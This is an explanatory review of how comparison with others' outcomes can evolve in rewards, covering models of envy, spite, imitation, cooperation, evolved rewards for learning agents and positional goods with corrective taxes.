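The forager therefore gets the high reward if her output has risen by at least as much as the average has. Statisticians call her change minus the average change a difference in differences. Say she collected 10 units last season and 12 this season, while the average rose from 8 to 11. She collected more than she did last season and more than the average, but her reference point is 10 + 11 − 8 = 13, so she does not get the high reward.

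Her peers' average output last season enters her reference point with the opposite sign to this season's because it indicates how much of her own past output was due to shared luck. If her peers' output rises permanently and hers does not, her reference point rises for one season and then returns to its old level, so she gets used to their success as well as her own. Rayo and Becker suggest that this could be why a neighbour who has always been richer is easier to bear than one who has recently overtaken us.

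This prediction distinguishes their model from simpler accounts of habit and envy, and they argue that surveys of happiness give it some indirect support. For a general rise in incomes not to make people less happy, the weights on own past income, peers' present income and peers' past income must add up to no more than 1. Suppose people compare themselves strongly with their peers (a weight of 0.9 on peers' present income) and get used to their own past income (a weight of 0.5). The weight on peers' past income must then be −0.4 or lower.

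The argument depends on surveys in which absolute income matters little to happiness once people have met their basic needs. *The evolution of happiness* (Collins, 2013) notes a dispute over a related finding, that average happiness barely rises as a country grows richer. Some attribute this finding to surveys that measure happiness on a scale with a fixed top.

### When comparison stops being harmless

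In Rayo and Becker's model, each forager's output depends only on her own choice and on luck, so the comparison cannot reward her for affecting other foragers' output.

Human groups are rarely like this, and in a small group the problem can be severe. Suppose a forager has one companion and can hide the path to a good tree. If she does, she loses 0.1 units of fruit and the companion loses 0.5, so her output relative to the companion's rises by 0.4. With the amount of luck assumed in the table, her chance of the high reward rises from 50% to about 61%, even though her own output has fallen. If she has a hundred peers and can mislead only one of them, her peers' average output falls by only 0.005 and her chance drops to about 46%.

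Comparison with a single companion therefore filters out most of the shared luck, but a single companion is also the easiest peer to exploit. A larger group doesn't protect against an action that harms everyone, as with the ten robots at the loading door. If harmful actions had been common and easy, selection for absolute output would have involved a trade-off between a more accurate reward and the fruit lost to sabotage. Rayo and Becker don't model this trade-off, so their result explains why an agent might compare itself with others but not how strongly it should do so when it can hurt them.

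The second premise is that the shocks are shared. If a forager compares herself with people in a valley whose weather is unrelated to hers, their luck adds noise to her reward, and she overlooks larger losses of effort than if she had ignored those people (last row of the table).

Rayo and Becker's argument concerns the environment of ancestral hunter-gatherers, and they say it is relevant today only to the extent that people still carry adaptations from that time. Even if the tendency to compare has survived, the conditions that made it useful may be gone. Someone who now compares herself with strangers in other trades and countries could have inherited the tendency but learn little from the comparison.

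### Learning what to do from others

Comparison can also help an agent before it acts. *Information-Based Relative Consumption Effects* (Samuelson, 2004) models an environment in which selection makes agents care about others' consumption to compensate for incomplete information. A forager, for example, may not know whether the season will be good enough to eat freely or whether to save her food. If others are eating freely, some of them may know that the season will be good.

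In Rayo and Becker's model, others' results help to judge an action after it has been taken. They change how satisfied the agent feels but not which action is best. In Samuelson's model, others' behaviour carries information about which action is best, so the agent has a reason to imitate them. Rayo and Becker describe Samuelson's explanation as a complement to their own, since imitation can be useful even when only absolute consumption matters. However, imitation should work poorly if everyone copies everyone else and no one has independent information.

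### Why agents might not foresee their own adjustment

A reference point that rises after a success could give an agent that plans ahead a reason to hold back now. In Rayo and Becker's simplest model of habit, a forager who foresaw this rise would not gain from holding back if she valued future reward less than present reward. Producing one unit less today would lower tomorrow's reference point by one unit, but that benefit would be worth less to her than today's loss. She could gain if the habit put enough weight on past output, but not if her reference point were a forecast based on underlying luck, because holding back would not change the forecast.

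Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, study a harder case, in which an early choice has later consequences. They start from a finding by Schkade and Kahneman that people expect to be much happier in California, although Californians are no happier than anyone else. Decision utility is the reward people expect when they choose, and experienced utility is the reward they feel afterwards. Robson and Samuelson argue that the gap between expected and felt reward may increase fitness.

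In the model, the agent chooses twice. The first choice affects a first-period result, which contributes to total fitness and may partly carry over to the second period. After seeing that result, the principal can move the second reward's threshold to the level that best guides the second choice. The threshold rises after a good first result and falls after a bad one. If the best second choice always adds the same expected amount of fitness, the agent's chance of the high second reward is 1/2 whatever it chose first. An agent that foresaw this adjustment and judged its first choice only by experienced utility would therefore have no reason to make that choice well. The model avoids this by giving the agent a decision utility that ignores the adjustment.

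They also give an example in which foresight leads to a bad choice instead of indifference. An agent invests an amount x between 0 and 1. It loses x² of fitness in the first period, and its best choice in the second period then returns 2x. If the first-period loss carries over in full, total fitness is 2x − 2x². An agent guided by decision utility chooses x = 0.5, for a total of 0.5. An agent that correctly foresees its experienced utility and is guided by it ignores the first-period loss, because its reference point will adjust to that loss, and chooses x = 1. Its total is zero, the same as if it had invested nothing.

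In Rayo and Becker's model, an agent can influence her own past result but not her peers' average. A forager who knows exactly how the peer comparison works therefore still has full reason to do her best. Peer comparison loses this advantage if she can influence her peers.

Robson and Samuelson conclude that replacing decision utility with experienced utility could only reduce fitness, but they reject the idea that people ought to maximise fitness. Their conclusion does not show whether agents are better off with such rewards.

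### Learning programs with an aspiration level

In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) use simulations to test whether comparison has a different benefit, faster learning. They use the optimal reward framework, which separates the objective reward, the designer's goal, from the subjective reward that the agent learns from. The designer tries many subjective rewards and keeps the one whose agents collect the most objective reward over their lifetimes. The search for a better reward for the worm-eating bird used the same approach.

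Their subjective reward has three parts:

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ).

Here r is the objective reward at each step. Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it just took, so r − Q compares the reward with the agent's expectation. The last term compares the reward with an aspiration level, ρ. The designer chooses ρ and the three weights, each between 0 and 1.

In the first experiment, the agent moves around a grid of 49 squares for 2,500 steps. One square has food and gives +1 for each step the agent spends there. Most other squares give nothing, two poisoned squares give −1, and two are hard to leave. The best agent with only the comparison part collected 2,097 on average, compared with 1,322 for the best agent with only the objective part. Adding the other parts to the comparison made no real difference.

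The comparison helps because it makes the agent explore. With the best aspiration level, 0.9, an empty square gives a subjective reward of −0.9. The agent soon assigns negative values to the squares it has visited. Unvisited squares keep their starting value of zero, so the agent moves to those instead. With only the objective reward, every empty square stays at zero and the agent wanders until it happens to find the food.

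The advantage was larger when the food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps. Over 5,000 steps, the comparison agent collected 2,669 and the objective agent 840. Dubey and colleagues explain the difference with a simpler environment of four squares, where each step's reward counts 99% as much as the previous step's. Staying at the food is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 to the objective agent, but only 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5 to a comparison agent with an aspiration level of 0.95. When the food disappears, the objective agent gets zero at each step and is slow to leave a square it values so highly, while the comparison agent gets −0.95 and soon leaves. Combining expectation with comparison raised the score in the larger grid to 2,846.

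A badly chosen aspiration level can cancel these gains. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 finds empty squares rewarding and will probably never discover the food. If the level is too high, every square seems bad and the agent learns a poor route. In a grid of 169 squares, where the agent jumped to a random square each time it reached the food, the comparison-only agent collected 103 and an agent that also used expectations collected 130. In a simpler version, which always returned the agent to its starting area, the agent came to value the starting squares so negatively that it began to avoid the food that would send it back there. Lowering the aspiration level by a tenth halfway through the agent's life raised the score from 132 to 145.

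The results were also mixed when agents repeatedly chose among ten options with random payoffs. When the options were almost equally good, comparison gave no benefit and lowered the agents' subjective rewards. When payoffs kept changing, an agent with a fixed aspiration level collected 30,880, less than the 32,220 collected by the agent using the objective reward, while an agent with a steadily rising aspiration level collected 34,609. In the standard version, where payoffs were stable and clearly different, the best comparison agent collected 4,796 and the objective agent 4,384. But a conventional method that deliberately tries uncertain options collected 4,876, so part of comparison's benefit comes from making up for the simple way these agents explore.

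Each of these experiments has only one agent, and the designer sets its aspiration level, so the reward does not depend on any peer's result. Dubey and colleagues suggest that agents could learn their aspirations from peers, and they list simulations with several agents as future work. Their results show that a well-chosen standard can speed up learning, but not that other agents' results would provide such a standard, or that agents using it would not interfere with one another.

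### What the principal stands for

Treating natural selection as a principal can suggest that it has more foresight than it does. Collins objects that biologists generally do without the metaphor, and he doubts that it justifies the extra complication. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) doubts that appealing to selection explains much in practice, even though natural selection produced all biological intelligence. He proposes instead that agents choose goals they expect to bring better results than they currently predict, so a goal loses its appeal once they have learned to reach it. His proposal also explains why people get used to good fortune, without reference to peers or shared luck. Such adaptation is therefore weak evidence for Rayo and Becker's explanation in particular.

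These models use optimisation to represent where a long process of selection ends, but selection may not reach the best possible reward. If offspring differ only slightly from their parents, a population can get stuck at a local optimum, a reward that is better than all similar ones but worse than some very different one. Rayo and Becker acknowledge this but argue that their model has only one local optimum, which is also the best reward overall. Their argument depends on the model's assumptions, including that the environment stays the same during selection.

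Robson and Samuelson treat evolution as solving a maximisation problem, though they don't believe it literally does. They justify this shortcut by a process in which types with higher fitness spread until the fittest dominates. For this to work, mutation must produce a rich enough variety of types, and each type's fitness must not depend on how common the other types are. The second requirement fails when individuals leave more descendants by outdoing their neighbours, because a type's success then depends on which types its neighbours are.

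## Selection for relative success, and the evolution of spite

The foragers in Rayo and Becker's model compare themselves with their peers, but selection depends only on how much fruit they bring home. The comparison is useful only because it filters out shared luck. Selection itself can also be relative. If a valley feeds a fixed number of animals, one animal's descendants can become more common only by displacing others', so an animal may gain from its neighbours' failures as well as its own success. Selection can then favour a relative reward even if the comparison gives the animal no useful information.

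### Harming oneself to harm another more

In 1970, William Hamilton asked whether evolution could produce spite. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, describe a game in which it can. Two animals each have two strategies, here called mild and harsh. Two mild animals get 8 each, and two harsh ones get 2 each. When a harsh animal meets a mild one, the harsh one gets 5 and the mild one gets 4.

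An animal gets a higher payoff by being mild, whatever the other does. But if a mutation makes one of two mild animals harsh, that animal's payoff falls by 3 and the other's by 4. Suppose each animal's chance of being the next to reproduce is proportional to its payoff. The offspring inherits its parent's strategy and replaces one of the two animals at random. The harsh type then takes over with probability 5/9, compared with 1/2 if payoffs made no difference. Once it has taken over, both animals get 2 instead of 8.

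Adding a third animal reverses the result. If each animal plays both of the others, a harsh mutant averages 5. Each mild animal gets 4 against the mutant and 8 against the other mild one, an average of 6. The mutant's chance of taking over is 28%, less than the one in three it would have by luck alone.

A larger group gives no such protection against an act that harms everyone at once, like the robot's at the loading door. In Chalub and Souza's public-good game, each player can put one unit into a pool, and all players then receive equal shares of the multiplied total. With four players and a multiplier of six, each unit contributed returns 1.5 to every player. A player who withholds a unit therefore loses 0.5, but the other three lose 1.5 each, so the withholder gains relative to them. With more than six players, withholding also raises the player's own payoff, so it is ordinary selfishness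 rather than spite.

Larger groups can sustain some spite when it harms others much more than it harms the spiteful individual. In the hawk–dove game, two animals want the same good, worth V. A hawk takes all of it from a dove, two doves get V/2 each, and two hawks lose a total of C by fighting, so each gets (V − C)/2. With V = 3, C = 10 and payoffs that affect reproduction only slightly, Chalub and Souza calculate that a single hawk is more likely than chance to take over in populations of up to 13, though at 13 the advantage is tiny. They add that there is little evidence on whether animals in small populations are more aggressive, and that small populations often consist of relatives, which tends to reduce aggression.

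### Schaffer's stable strategy

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, mutants with another strategy cannot spread. The usual definition assumes an infinite population, and a strategy that meets it is always a Nash equilibrium. In 1988, the economist Mark Schaffer proposed a version for finite populations, which Alós-Ferrer and Ania (2002), in *The Evolutionary Logic of Feeling Small*, set out as follows. Suppose that N players all use strategy s and one of them switches to s′. Then s is stable if, for every possible s′,

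payoff of the player who switched to s′ ≤ payoff of each player who stayed with s.

Both payoffs are those after the switch. A Nash equilibrium, by contrast, ignores what happens to the others.

Schaffer observed that, in a symmetric game, a strategy s is stable in this sense exactly when everyone playing s is a Nash equilibrium of the game played for relative payoffs, where each player receives its own payoff minus the others' average. While everyone uses s, every relative payoff is zero. When one player switches to s′, its relative payoff becomes the left side of the inequality minus the right side, so the inequality holds for every s′ exactly when no switch gives a positive relative payoff. Whatever the animals themselves want, the strategies that are stable under selection in a small population are therefore the same as the equilibrium strategies when a designer sets the comparison weight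 α to 1.

With two animals, only the harsh strategy in the small game is stable. If one of two harsh animals turns mild, its own payoff rises from 2 to 4, but the other's rises from 2 to 5.

A stable strategy may not exist. In rock–paper–scissors, every choice loses to some other choice, so a population that settles on any of them is open to invasion. *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2011) proves that, with two players, a stable strategy exists unless, for every action, some other action earns more when the two meet. If the players have only two actions, at least one is always stable.

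Relative and absolute selection sometimes produce the same equilibrium. Guse, Hehenkamp and Possajennikov (2008), in *On the Equivalence of Nash and Evolutionary Equilibrium in Finite Populations*, show that this happens if no player's move can raise or lower everyone's payoff, since spite requires a move that hurts both sides. It also happens if each move changes the mover's own payoff by more than anyone else's. This second condition is hard to meet when actions vary smoothly, as firms' outputs do. At a Nash equilibrium, a very small change in a firm's output has almost no effect on its own profit, so even a weak effect on its rivals is larger. Guse and colleagues conclude that the Nash and evolutionary equilibria always differ in a market of this kind.

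### Large populations and pairwise contests

Under the standard replicator dynamics, which assume an infinite population, a spiteful animal lowers its own fitness but harms a vanishingly small share of the others, so its fitness falls below the average.

Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, keep the infinite population but compare payoffs within random pairs of animals. After each contest, the type with the higher payoff may replace the type with the lower one, with a probability proportional to the difference. The rest of the population does not affect the outcome, so a spiteful animal gains the full advantage of hurting its opponent more than itself.

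They also consider mixtures, in which the pairwise contest has weight α and the standard comparison has weight 1 − α. The population then evolves as the standard model predicts when each animal's payoff is reduced by α times its opponent's payoff, so α is the comparison weight. To illustrate this, Morgan and Steiglitz simulated 1,000 animals playing the hawk–dove game with V = 0.4 and C = 0.6. The table gives the final number of hawks and the average payoff it implies.

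| α | Hawks among 1,000 animals | Average payoff per contest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 667 | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 815 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | −0.1 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | −0.1 |

A weight of only 0.1 eliminates nearly all of the animals' gain, and at 0.2 the doves disappear. A large population therefore protects against spite only if an animal's success depends on how it compares with the whole population rather than with its current opponent.

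Morgan and Steiglitz expect α to be small in nature, because an animal's survival usually depends on much more than single contests. Whether animals are spiteful at all is disputed. One biologist proposed in 1977 that birds defend territories out of spite, but two later analyses concluded that selection could support such behaviour only slightly, and only in small populations. The pairwise model shows that those limits depend on how individuals' success is compared, though it contains no data on real animals.

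### Copying the most successful firm

Imitation can take the place of reproduction. Schaffer showed in 1989 that when two firms compete by choosing their outputs, the stable strategy is the competitive output, the one that maximises profit if a firm takes the market price as given. Alós-Ferrer and Ania report that Vega-Redondo extended this result to any number of firms in 1997. He also showed that firms that imitate one another end up at the competitive price in the long run.

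The reason is that all the firms sell at the same price. If they also have the same unit cost, the firm that sells the most earns the most whenever the price exceeds that cost. In the market with two firms, a firm that raises its output from 30 to 31 loses less profit than its rival does, so the rival copies it. Outputs keep rising until each firm produces 45 and the price equals the unit cost. If a firm then cuts its output to 44, it earns 44 instead of nothing, but its rival earns 45 and so does not copy the cut.

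Both firms end up with no profit even though neither wanted to hurt the other. They only copied whichever firm looked successful, and that was the firm whose expansion had hurt its rival more than itself. The process depends on firms being able to see one another's outputs and profits. A firm that worked out its own best output instead of copying would stop at 30.

Buyers benefit from this, but Alós-Ferrer and Ania show that the same argument applies to shared resources, where it may benefit nobody. Suppose two fishers share a lake, an hour's fishing costs the equivalent of one fish, and x hours in total bring in 10x − x² fish, which they divide in proportion to their hours. If each maximizes their own gain, they fish for 3 hours each, catch 24 fish in total, and are each 9 fish better off after costs. If they imitate whoever did better, they end up fishing for 4.5 hours each and catching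 9 fish in total, which only covers their costs. Anyone who buys fish from them also has fewer to buy.

### When rivals give way

Relative motives can also spread when selection depends only on absolute payoff. In *On the Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997) study games that mix players who care only about their own payoff with players who also care about its ratio to the average. In a wide range of these games, the second kind earn more.

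Subtracting the rival's profit, instead of dividing by the average, produces the same pattern in the market with two firms. If firm 1 has α = 1 and firm 2 cares only about its own profit, firm 1 makes 45 units whatever firm 2 does, and firm 2's best response is to cut its output to 22.5. Firm 1 then earns 1,012.5, more than the 900 it would earn if it too cared only about profit, and firm 2 earns 506.25. Firm 1's motive works as a commitment, leading to the same outputs as when a firm that cares only about profit moves first.

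This works only if the rival recognises the motive, or at least anticipates the behaviour. Koçkesen and colleagues meet this condition by assuming that players reach an equilibrium given one another's true aims. If firm 2 took firm 1 for an ordinary firm and kept making 30 units, firm 1 would earn only 675, less than it would have earned without its relative motive. Firm 2 might still learn from experience, since it needs to know only what firm 1 will produce, not why.

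The advantage also shrinks as the motive spreads, because two firms with α = 1 drive each other's profits to zero. Suppose firms from a large population meet in random pairs, recognise each other's motives, and leave successors in proportion to their profits. If α can only be 0 or 1, the population settles with about 18% of firms at α = 1. It is unstable when either no firms or all firms have relative motives.

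Koçkesen and colleagues find the advantage in markets where firms choose outputs, and also in public-good games, the use of common resources, the search for trading partners and arms races. In some public-good games it arises much as it does in those markets. The player who cares about position contributes less, and the others contribute more to make up for it.

In an arms race, the rival responds to a buildup by arming more instead of yielding. Suppose each country's payoff is 100 + 10d − d²/2 − x²/2, where x is its own level of arms and d is its lead over the other country. If both maximize only their own payoff, each chooses 10 and gets 50. If one instead maximizes its own payoff minus half of the other's, it chooses 14, the other responds with 12, and their payoffs fall to 20 and 6. The first country ends up ahead of its rival, but 30 worse off than if it had maximized only its own payoff.

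Whether the motive spreads here again depends on which players selection compares. The motive does well if selection compares the two countries with each other and badly if selection compares them with pairs that have armed less. Koçkesen and colleagues test for stability in the first way, by comparing a mutant's payoff with the average payoff of the other players in the same game. Their conclusion that a population of purely self-interested players can be invaded is therefore weaker for arms races than for markets.

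They also give exceptions, such as a version of the hawk–dove game in which two doves get 10 each, two hawks get 1 each, and a hawk gets 15 against a dove's 5. One player has to back down, and in one equilibrium the player who cares about relative payoff does so, getting 5 while the other gets 15.

### When position gets in the way of a joint gain

Concern for position can also prevent people from working together. *Concern with Relative Position and Productive Social Cooperation* (Tyssedal, 2024) starts from the stag hunt, a standard model of cooperation. Two hunters who go after a stag together get 10 each. Either can catch a hare alone, worth 4, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. If both care only about their own catch, hunting the stag together is an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching to a hare.

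Tyssedal then assumes that each hunter puts relative position first and uses the size of the catch only to break ties. A hunter's best outcome is now to catch a hare while the other waits for the stag, because he gets 4 and the other gets 0. This turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better to defect whatever the other does, though both prefer hunting the stag together to catching a hare each. He acknowledges that always putting position first is a strong assumption. But the result doesn't need it. If the reward is one's own catch minus α times the other's, a hunter does better to abandon the stag hunt once α exceeds 0.6.

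The result depends on whom the hunters compare themselves with. A hunter who deserts his partner gets ahead of him but falls behind every pair in the village that brought home a stag. Tyssedal argues that, over time, hunters who keep cooperating will rise above those who don't, so concern for position could also strengthen the incentive to cooperate with reliable partners. He reports a related model by Bilancini and Boncinelli (2022), which adds a tournament to the stag hunt. In that model, cooperation prevails when only a few hunters at the top receive a prize, because a hare is never enough to win one, but it does not prevail when many hunters receive prizes.

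Concern for position also affects how the hunters share what they catch. If the hunt needs both of them and neither will accept falling behind, they can agree only on an equal division. A weak hunter who would rather eat hare than take the smaller share can therefore get half the stag, even if the other did most of the work. Tyssedal suggests that this could have helped to produce both envy and a sense of fairness. The model shows only that this conjecture about human ancestors is coherent.

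### Evolving the rewards of learning programs

Researchers can also run the process on a computer by letting programs learn from rewards while selection acts more slowly on the rewards themselves. Two DeepMind experiments in 2018 did this with different selection rules.

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play capture the flag, a video game in which two teams try to carry off each other's flags. Teams of two played for five minutes, and the team with more captures won. An agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because one result at the end gives little information about which of thousands of actions helped. The researchers therefore gave each agent its own set of rewards for 13 kinds of game event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an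 opponent, which sends the opponent back to base.

The agents learned from these rewards, but selection depended on winning. From time to time, the program estimated an agent's chance of beating another. If that chance was low enough, the agent copied the other's behaviour and rewards, and each copied reward had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%. Early in training, the agents' rewards gave heavy weight to picking up the opponents' flag. Over 450,000 games that weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent capturing the flag doubled.

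The rewards thus came to depend more on hindering the other team, as one would expect when agents are selected for winning. This served the designers, who wanted agents that win. But it is weak evidence that relative selection causes such a shift, because Jaderberg and colleagues did not report a run that selected agents only on their own captures, and because defending also becomes more useful as opponents improve.

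In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) studied two games in which everyone can gain or lose together. They drew groups of five from a population of 50 agents. In Cleanup, agents collect apples worth one point each, but the apples stop growing unless someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back only if the agents leave enough unpicked. Agents could also tag one another, which took 1 point from the tagger and 50 from the victim.

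Each agent's reward was its own points plus an extra term, which a small neural network calculated from every player's recent points. The network's settings evolved, and they could make an agent generous, selfish or spiteful. Without the extra term, groups scored about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. The Harvest score is what groups get by picking everything as fast as they can.

When each agent had its own network and selection depended on its own points, random groups did no better in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest. Wang and colleagues describe the rewards that evolved as selfish. Those rewards need not have been spiteful, even though tagging is destructive. In a population of 50, the tagger loses 1 point and lowers the others' average by 50/49, or about 1.02, so a tag directly gains the tagger only about 0.02 points relative to that average.

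Two changes led to cooperation. The first grouped agents by how cooperative they had recently been, so that cooperators mostly met each other, but this helped only if the agents also had evolving reward networks. The second gave all five players in a game the same reward network and selected networks on the group's total points, while still selecting each agent's behaviour on its own points. This worked even with random groups, and it matched the scores of a reward that researchers had designed by hand to discourage inequality. In Cleanup, the evolved networks mostly made agents value other agents' points, which amounts to a negative comparison weight.

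Wang and colleagues assumed that every agent could see exactly how many points the others received, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. Their method also requires a designer who can measure the group's total and select on it.

More recent work uses language models to design the rewards. In *EvoNav* (2026), a language model writes reward functions for robot navigation as code, then modifies and combines them over several generations using their performance scores. Choosing the best of many candidates also depends on comparison, but if each is tested separately, it can't win by making the others perform worse.

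Selection can also act on a population of language models. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic competed with classic strategies and made almost 32,000 decisions. The chance that a match would end after each round ranged from 10% to 75% across the tournaments, and one tournament kept adding a player that moved at random so that the population would not settle. Selection in these tournaments acts on whole players and their strategies, and the players' rewards do not evolve.

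## Positional goods and who bears the loss

Comparison can make people worse off even when it doesn't change what they do. If people on a street judge their cars partly by their neighbours' cars, each new car makes everyone else somewhat less satisfied with their own, even if its owner would have bought it anyway. Economists call a good positional when its value to its owner depends on how it compares with what others have. The loss can fall on the people who compare themselves, on the designer, or on both, depending on the form of the comparison.

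### Scarce places, being ahead, and what rank brings

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Economic growth can give every household a washing machine, but not a house on the quietest street or one of the few top jobs. A family may want such a house only for the quiet, without caring what the neighbours have. But there are too few of these houses to go round, so whether the family gets one depends on how it ranks against others.

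In 1985, Robert Frank defined a positional good as one whose value to its owner depends relatively strongly on how it compares with what other people own. If every owner wants a house that is larger than average, builders can't satisfy them all, however many large houses they build.

Someone who takes no pleasure in being ahead may still want a high rank for what it brings. *Incorporating Concern for Relative Wealth into Economic Models* (Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite, 1995) illustrates this with a model of marriage. Women produce one good by working, and men own fixed amounts of another. Couples share everything, so everyone wants the richest partner available. The woman who produces the most marries the richest man, the second-highest producer marries the second-richest man, and so on.

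In one case of the worked example, a woman who outranks a share j of the other women produces √j units per unit of effort, and the man at the same rank owns j units. Effort l lowers her payoff by l². If her output did not affect whom she married, she would choose l = √j/2 and produce j/2. When women compete for partners, each extra unit of output also brings her a partner who owns one more unit, so she doubles her effort and produces j.

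The same couples would form if every woman worked half as hard. For the median woman, the extra work is a burden of 0.375 and adds 0.25 to the couple's output, so her net loss is 0.125. Her partner shares the extra output without doing the work, so he gains 0.25. In this case the women bear the loss, which is half the size of the men's gain.

Nobody gains in a second version, where men can't see women's wealth. Each woman's output is now fixed, and the richer women destroy part of theirs to show that they can afford to. Cole and colleagues' equations imply that if the richest woman has 2.7 times as much as the poorest, she destroys 43% of her output and the median woman destroys 32% of hers. If the richest has only about 10% more than the poorest, she destroys 61%, because small differences in spending then decide who marries whom. The same couples form as would if men could see women's wealth,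 but they have less to share.

Both versions depend on prizes that go to whoever ranks highest. A buyer of land gives up money, whereas a woman in the first version keeps the output that wins her a rich partner. Cole and colleagues argue that many desirable things, such as seats on charity boards, are allocated this way, and promotions at work are often similar. The standard theorems on market efficiency don't apply to such prizes.

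### Frank's argument for restraint

Frank argued that a concern for position leads people to spend their money badly even by their own standards. His argument has four steps:

1. People judge some of what they have by comparing it with what others have.
2. They do this more for some goods than for others, for instance more for houses than for savings.
3. Each person takes other people's spending as given and spends more on the positional goods, since this also improves his or her standing.
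4. When everyone does this, nobody's standing improves, and everyone has less to spend on the rest.

It follows that everyone would gain if all cut back together, though nobody gains by cutting back alone.

In *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, Hopkins and Kornienko (2004) model a game in which people with different incomes divide their money between conspicuous goods, which others can see, and everything else. Their reward depends on what they consume and on their rank in conspicuous spending. In equilibrium, richer people spend more on conspicuous goods, so everyone's rank in spending matches their rank in income. People still overspend, because anyone who cut back alone would drop below those who are slightly poorer.

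If incomes rise across a society, almost everyone spends more on conspicuous goods. Anyone whose income stays the same is worse off, because they now outrank fewer people and face richer competitors. Growth does not necessarily make everyone worse off, however, because most people now have higher incomes.

*Status, Affluence, and Inequality*, by Hopkins and Kornienko, compares people who hold the same rank before and after a change in incomes. Raising the lowest incomes makes the poorest better off, but people in the middle then face stronger competition from below and can end up worse off even if their own incomes have risen.

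These results assume that people care about their rank. Hopkins (2021), in *Cardinal Sins?*, assumes instead that they care how far their visible spending is from other people's. In his simplest example, a person with an income of 100 would spend 50 on visible goods if they made no comparison. If the gap between their own and average visible spending counts half as much as the spending itself, and the average income is also 100, they spend 60. If the average income then rises to 150, they spend 65, leaving 35 for everything else.

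Whether everyone gains from restraint depends on the direction in which people compare themselves. If people dislike being behind and enjoy being ahead, Hopkins finds that everyone is better off when all spend the amounts that maximise total welfare. If they only dislike being behind, the richest person loses. Hopkins compares this person to a factory that pollutes a river and suffers nothing itself, because the richest person's spending bothers everyone below and nobody else's spending bothers the richest. Taxes and subsidies could compensate the rich, but balancing the budget would require taxing the poor's ordinary consumption to subsidise that of the rich.

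### A loss without any change in behaviour

Suppose each person in a large population chooses an amount x of a visible good and receives the reward

u = x − βx̄ − x²/2,

where x̄ is the average amount and x²/2 is the cost. The weight is β here, not α, because it multiplies the others' consumption and leaves out what they pay for it.

One person has almost no effect on x̄, so each person gains from consuming more as long as x is below 1. Everyone therefore chooses x = 1, whatever β is. At β = 0.5, each person gets 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If everyone chose 0.5 instead, each would get 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125.

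This fits the spillover condition, because one person's x does not affect the value or cost of another's consumption. But it does lower the others' reward, which is enough to make everyone better off if all consume less.

A tax of β on each unit leads people to stop at x = 1 − β, the best common level. Economists call this a corrective tax because it charges people for a harm they would otherwise ignore. At β = 0.5, everyone pays 0.25 in tax. If the government returns the revenue in equal shares, each person ends with the full 0.125. If it spends the money on something they don't value, each ends with −0.125 and would have been better off without the tax.

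The tax removes the excess consumption, but people still mind what the others have. Even with the revenue returned, each person therefore gets less than the 0.5 they would get if people did not compare themselves at all.

Suppose a designer wants to maximize the total of x − x²/2 and does not care how people feel about one another's consumption. This total is largest when everyone chooses x = 1, so the designer gets the best outcome at any β. The tax would reduce x − x²/2 from 0.5 to 0.375 per person. The loss from the comparison falls entirely on the agents, as it does on the foragers in Rayo and Becker's model, whose envy does not reduce the fruit they collect.

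A designer also has to decide whether such a loss should count. In *Biological welfare economics*, Burnham and Phelan (2023) discuss Pareto improvements, which are changes that make some people happier and nobody less happy. They ask whether a society should welcome extra food, cars and appliances for half its people if nobody takes anything from the other half. In the example, a gift of 0.2 units to half the population raises the average by 0.1. At β = 0.5, everyone without a gift loses 0.05, so the gift is not a Pareto improvement even though nobody has fewer goods. Burnham and Phelan argue that people's happiness is a poor measure of how well a society is doing, because it evolved to serve reproduction. A designer who agreed might ignore the 0.05 loss, but would then need a reason other than happiness to value the gift.

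### When the designer loses too

The designer gets the best outcome only because the comparison doesn't change how much each person gains from another unit of x. Many comparisons increase that gain. In the table, other terms replace −βx̄, and the designer's goal for each person is still x − x²/2. The last column gives each person's reward at the best common level of x.

| What comparison adds to x − x²/2 | Each person's choice | Designer's goal per person | Reward per person | Reward at the best common level |
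|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 (x = 1) |
| Minus half the average, −0.5x̄ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 (x = 0.5) |
| Half of one's lead, 0.5(x − x̄) | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.5 (x = 1) |
| Three quarters of the ratio, 0.75x/x̄ | 1.5 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.25 (x = 1) |
| Half the share of people one outspends | 1 to 2, average 1.67 | 0.25 on average | 0.5 | 0.75 on average (x = 1, with lots breaking ties) |

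When people get extra enjoyment equal to half their lead over others, each extra unit they consume brings them 0.5 more than it is worth in itself. Everyone consumes 1.5, nobody is ahead, and the designer loses 0.125 per person, as the agents lose too. The same happens in a version of Hopkins's model where status is simply added to the reward. People overspend there, but they would not spend more if others spent more.

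With a ratio, the incentive also depends on how much others have. If x̄ is 1.5, another unit improves the ratio by 1/1.5, so the comparison adds 0.5 to the incentive. If x̄ were 3, the comparison would add only 0.25, and the best choice would fall from 1.5 to 1.25. Higher spending by others therefore leads a person to spend less here, whereas it leads to more spending in Hopkins's example.

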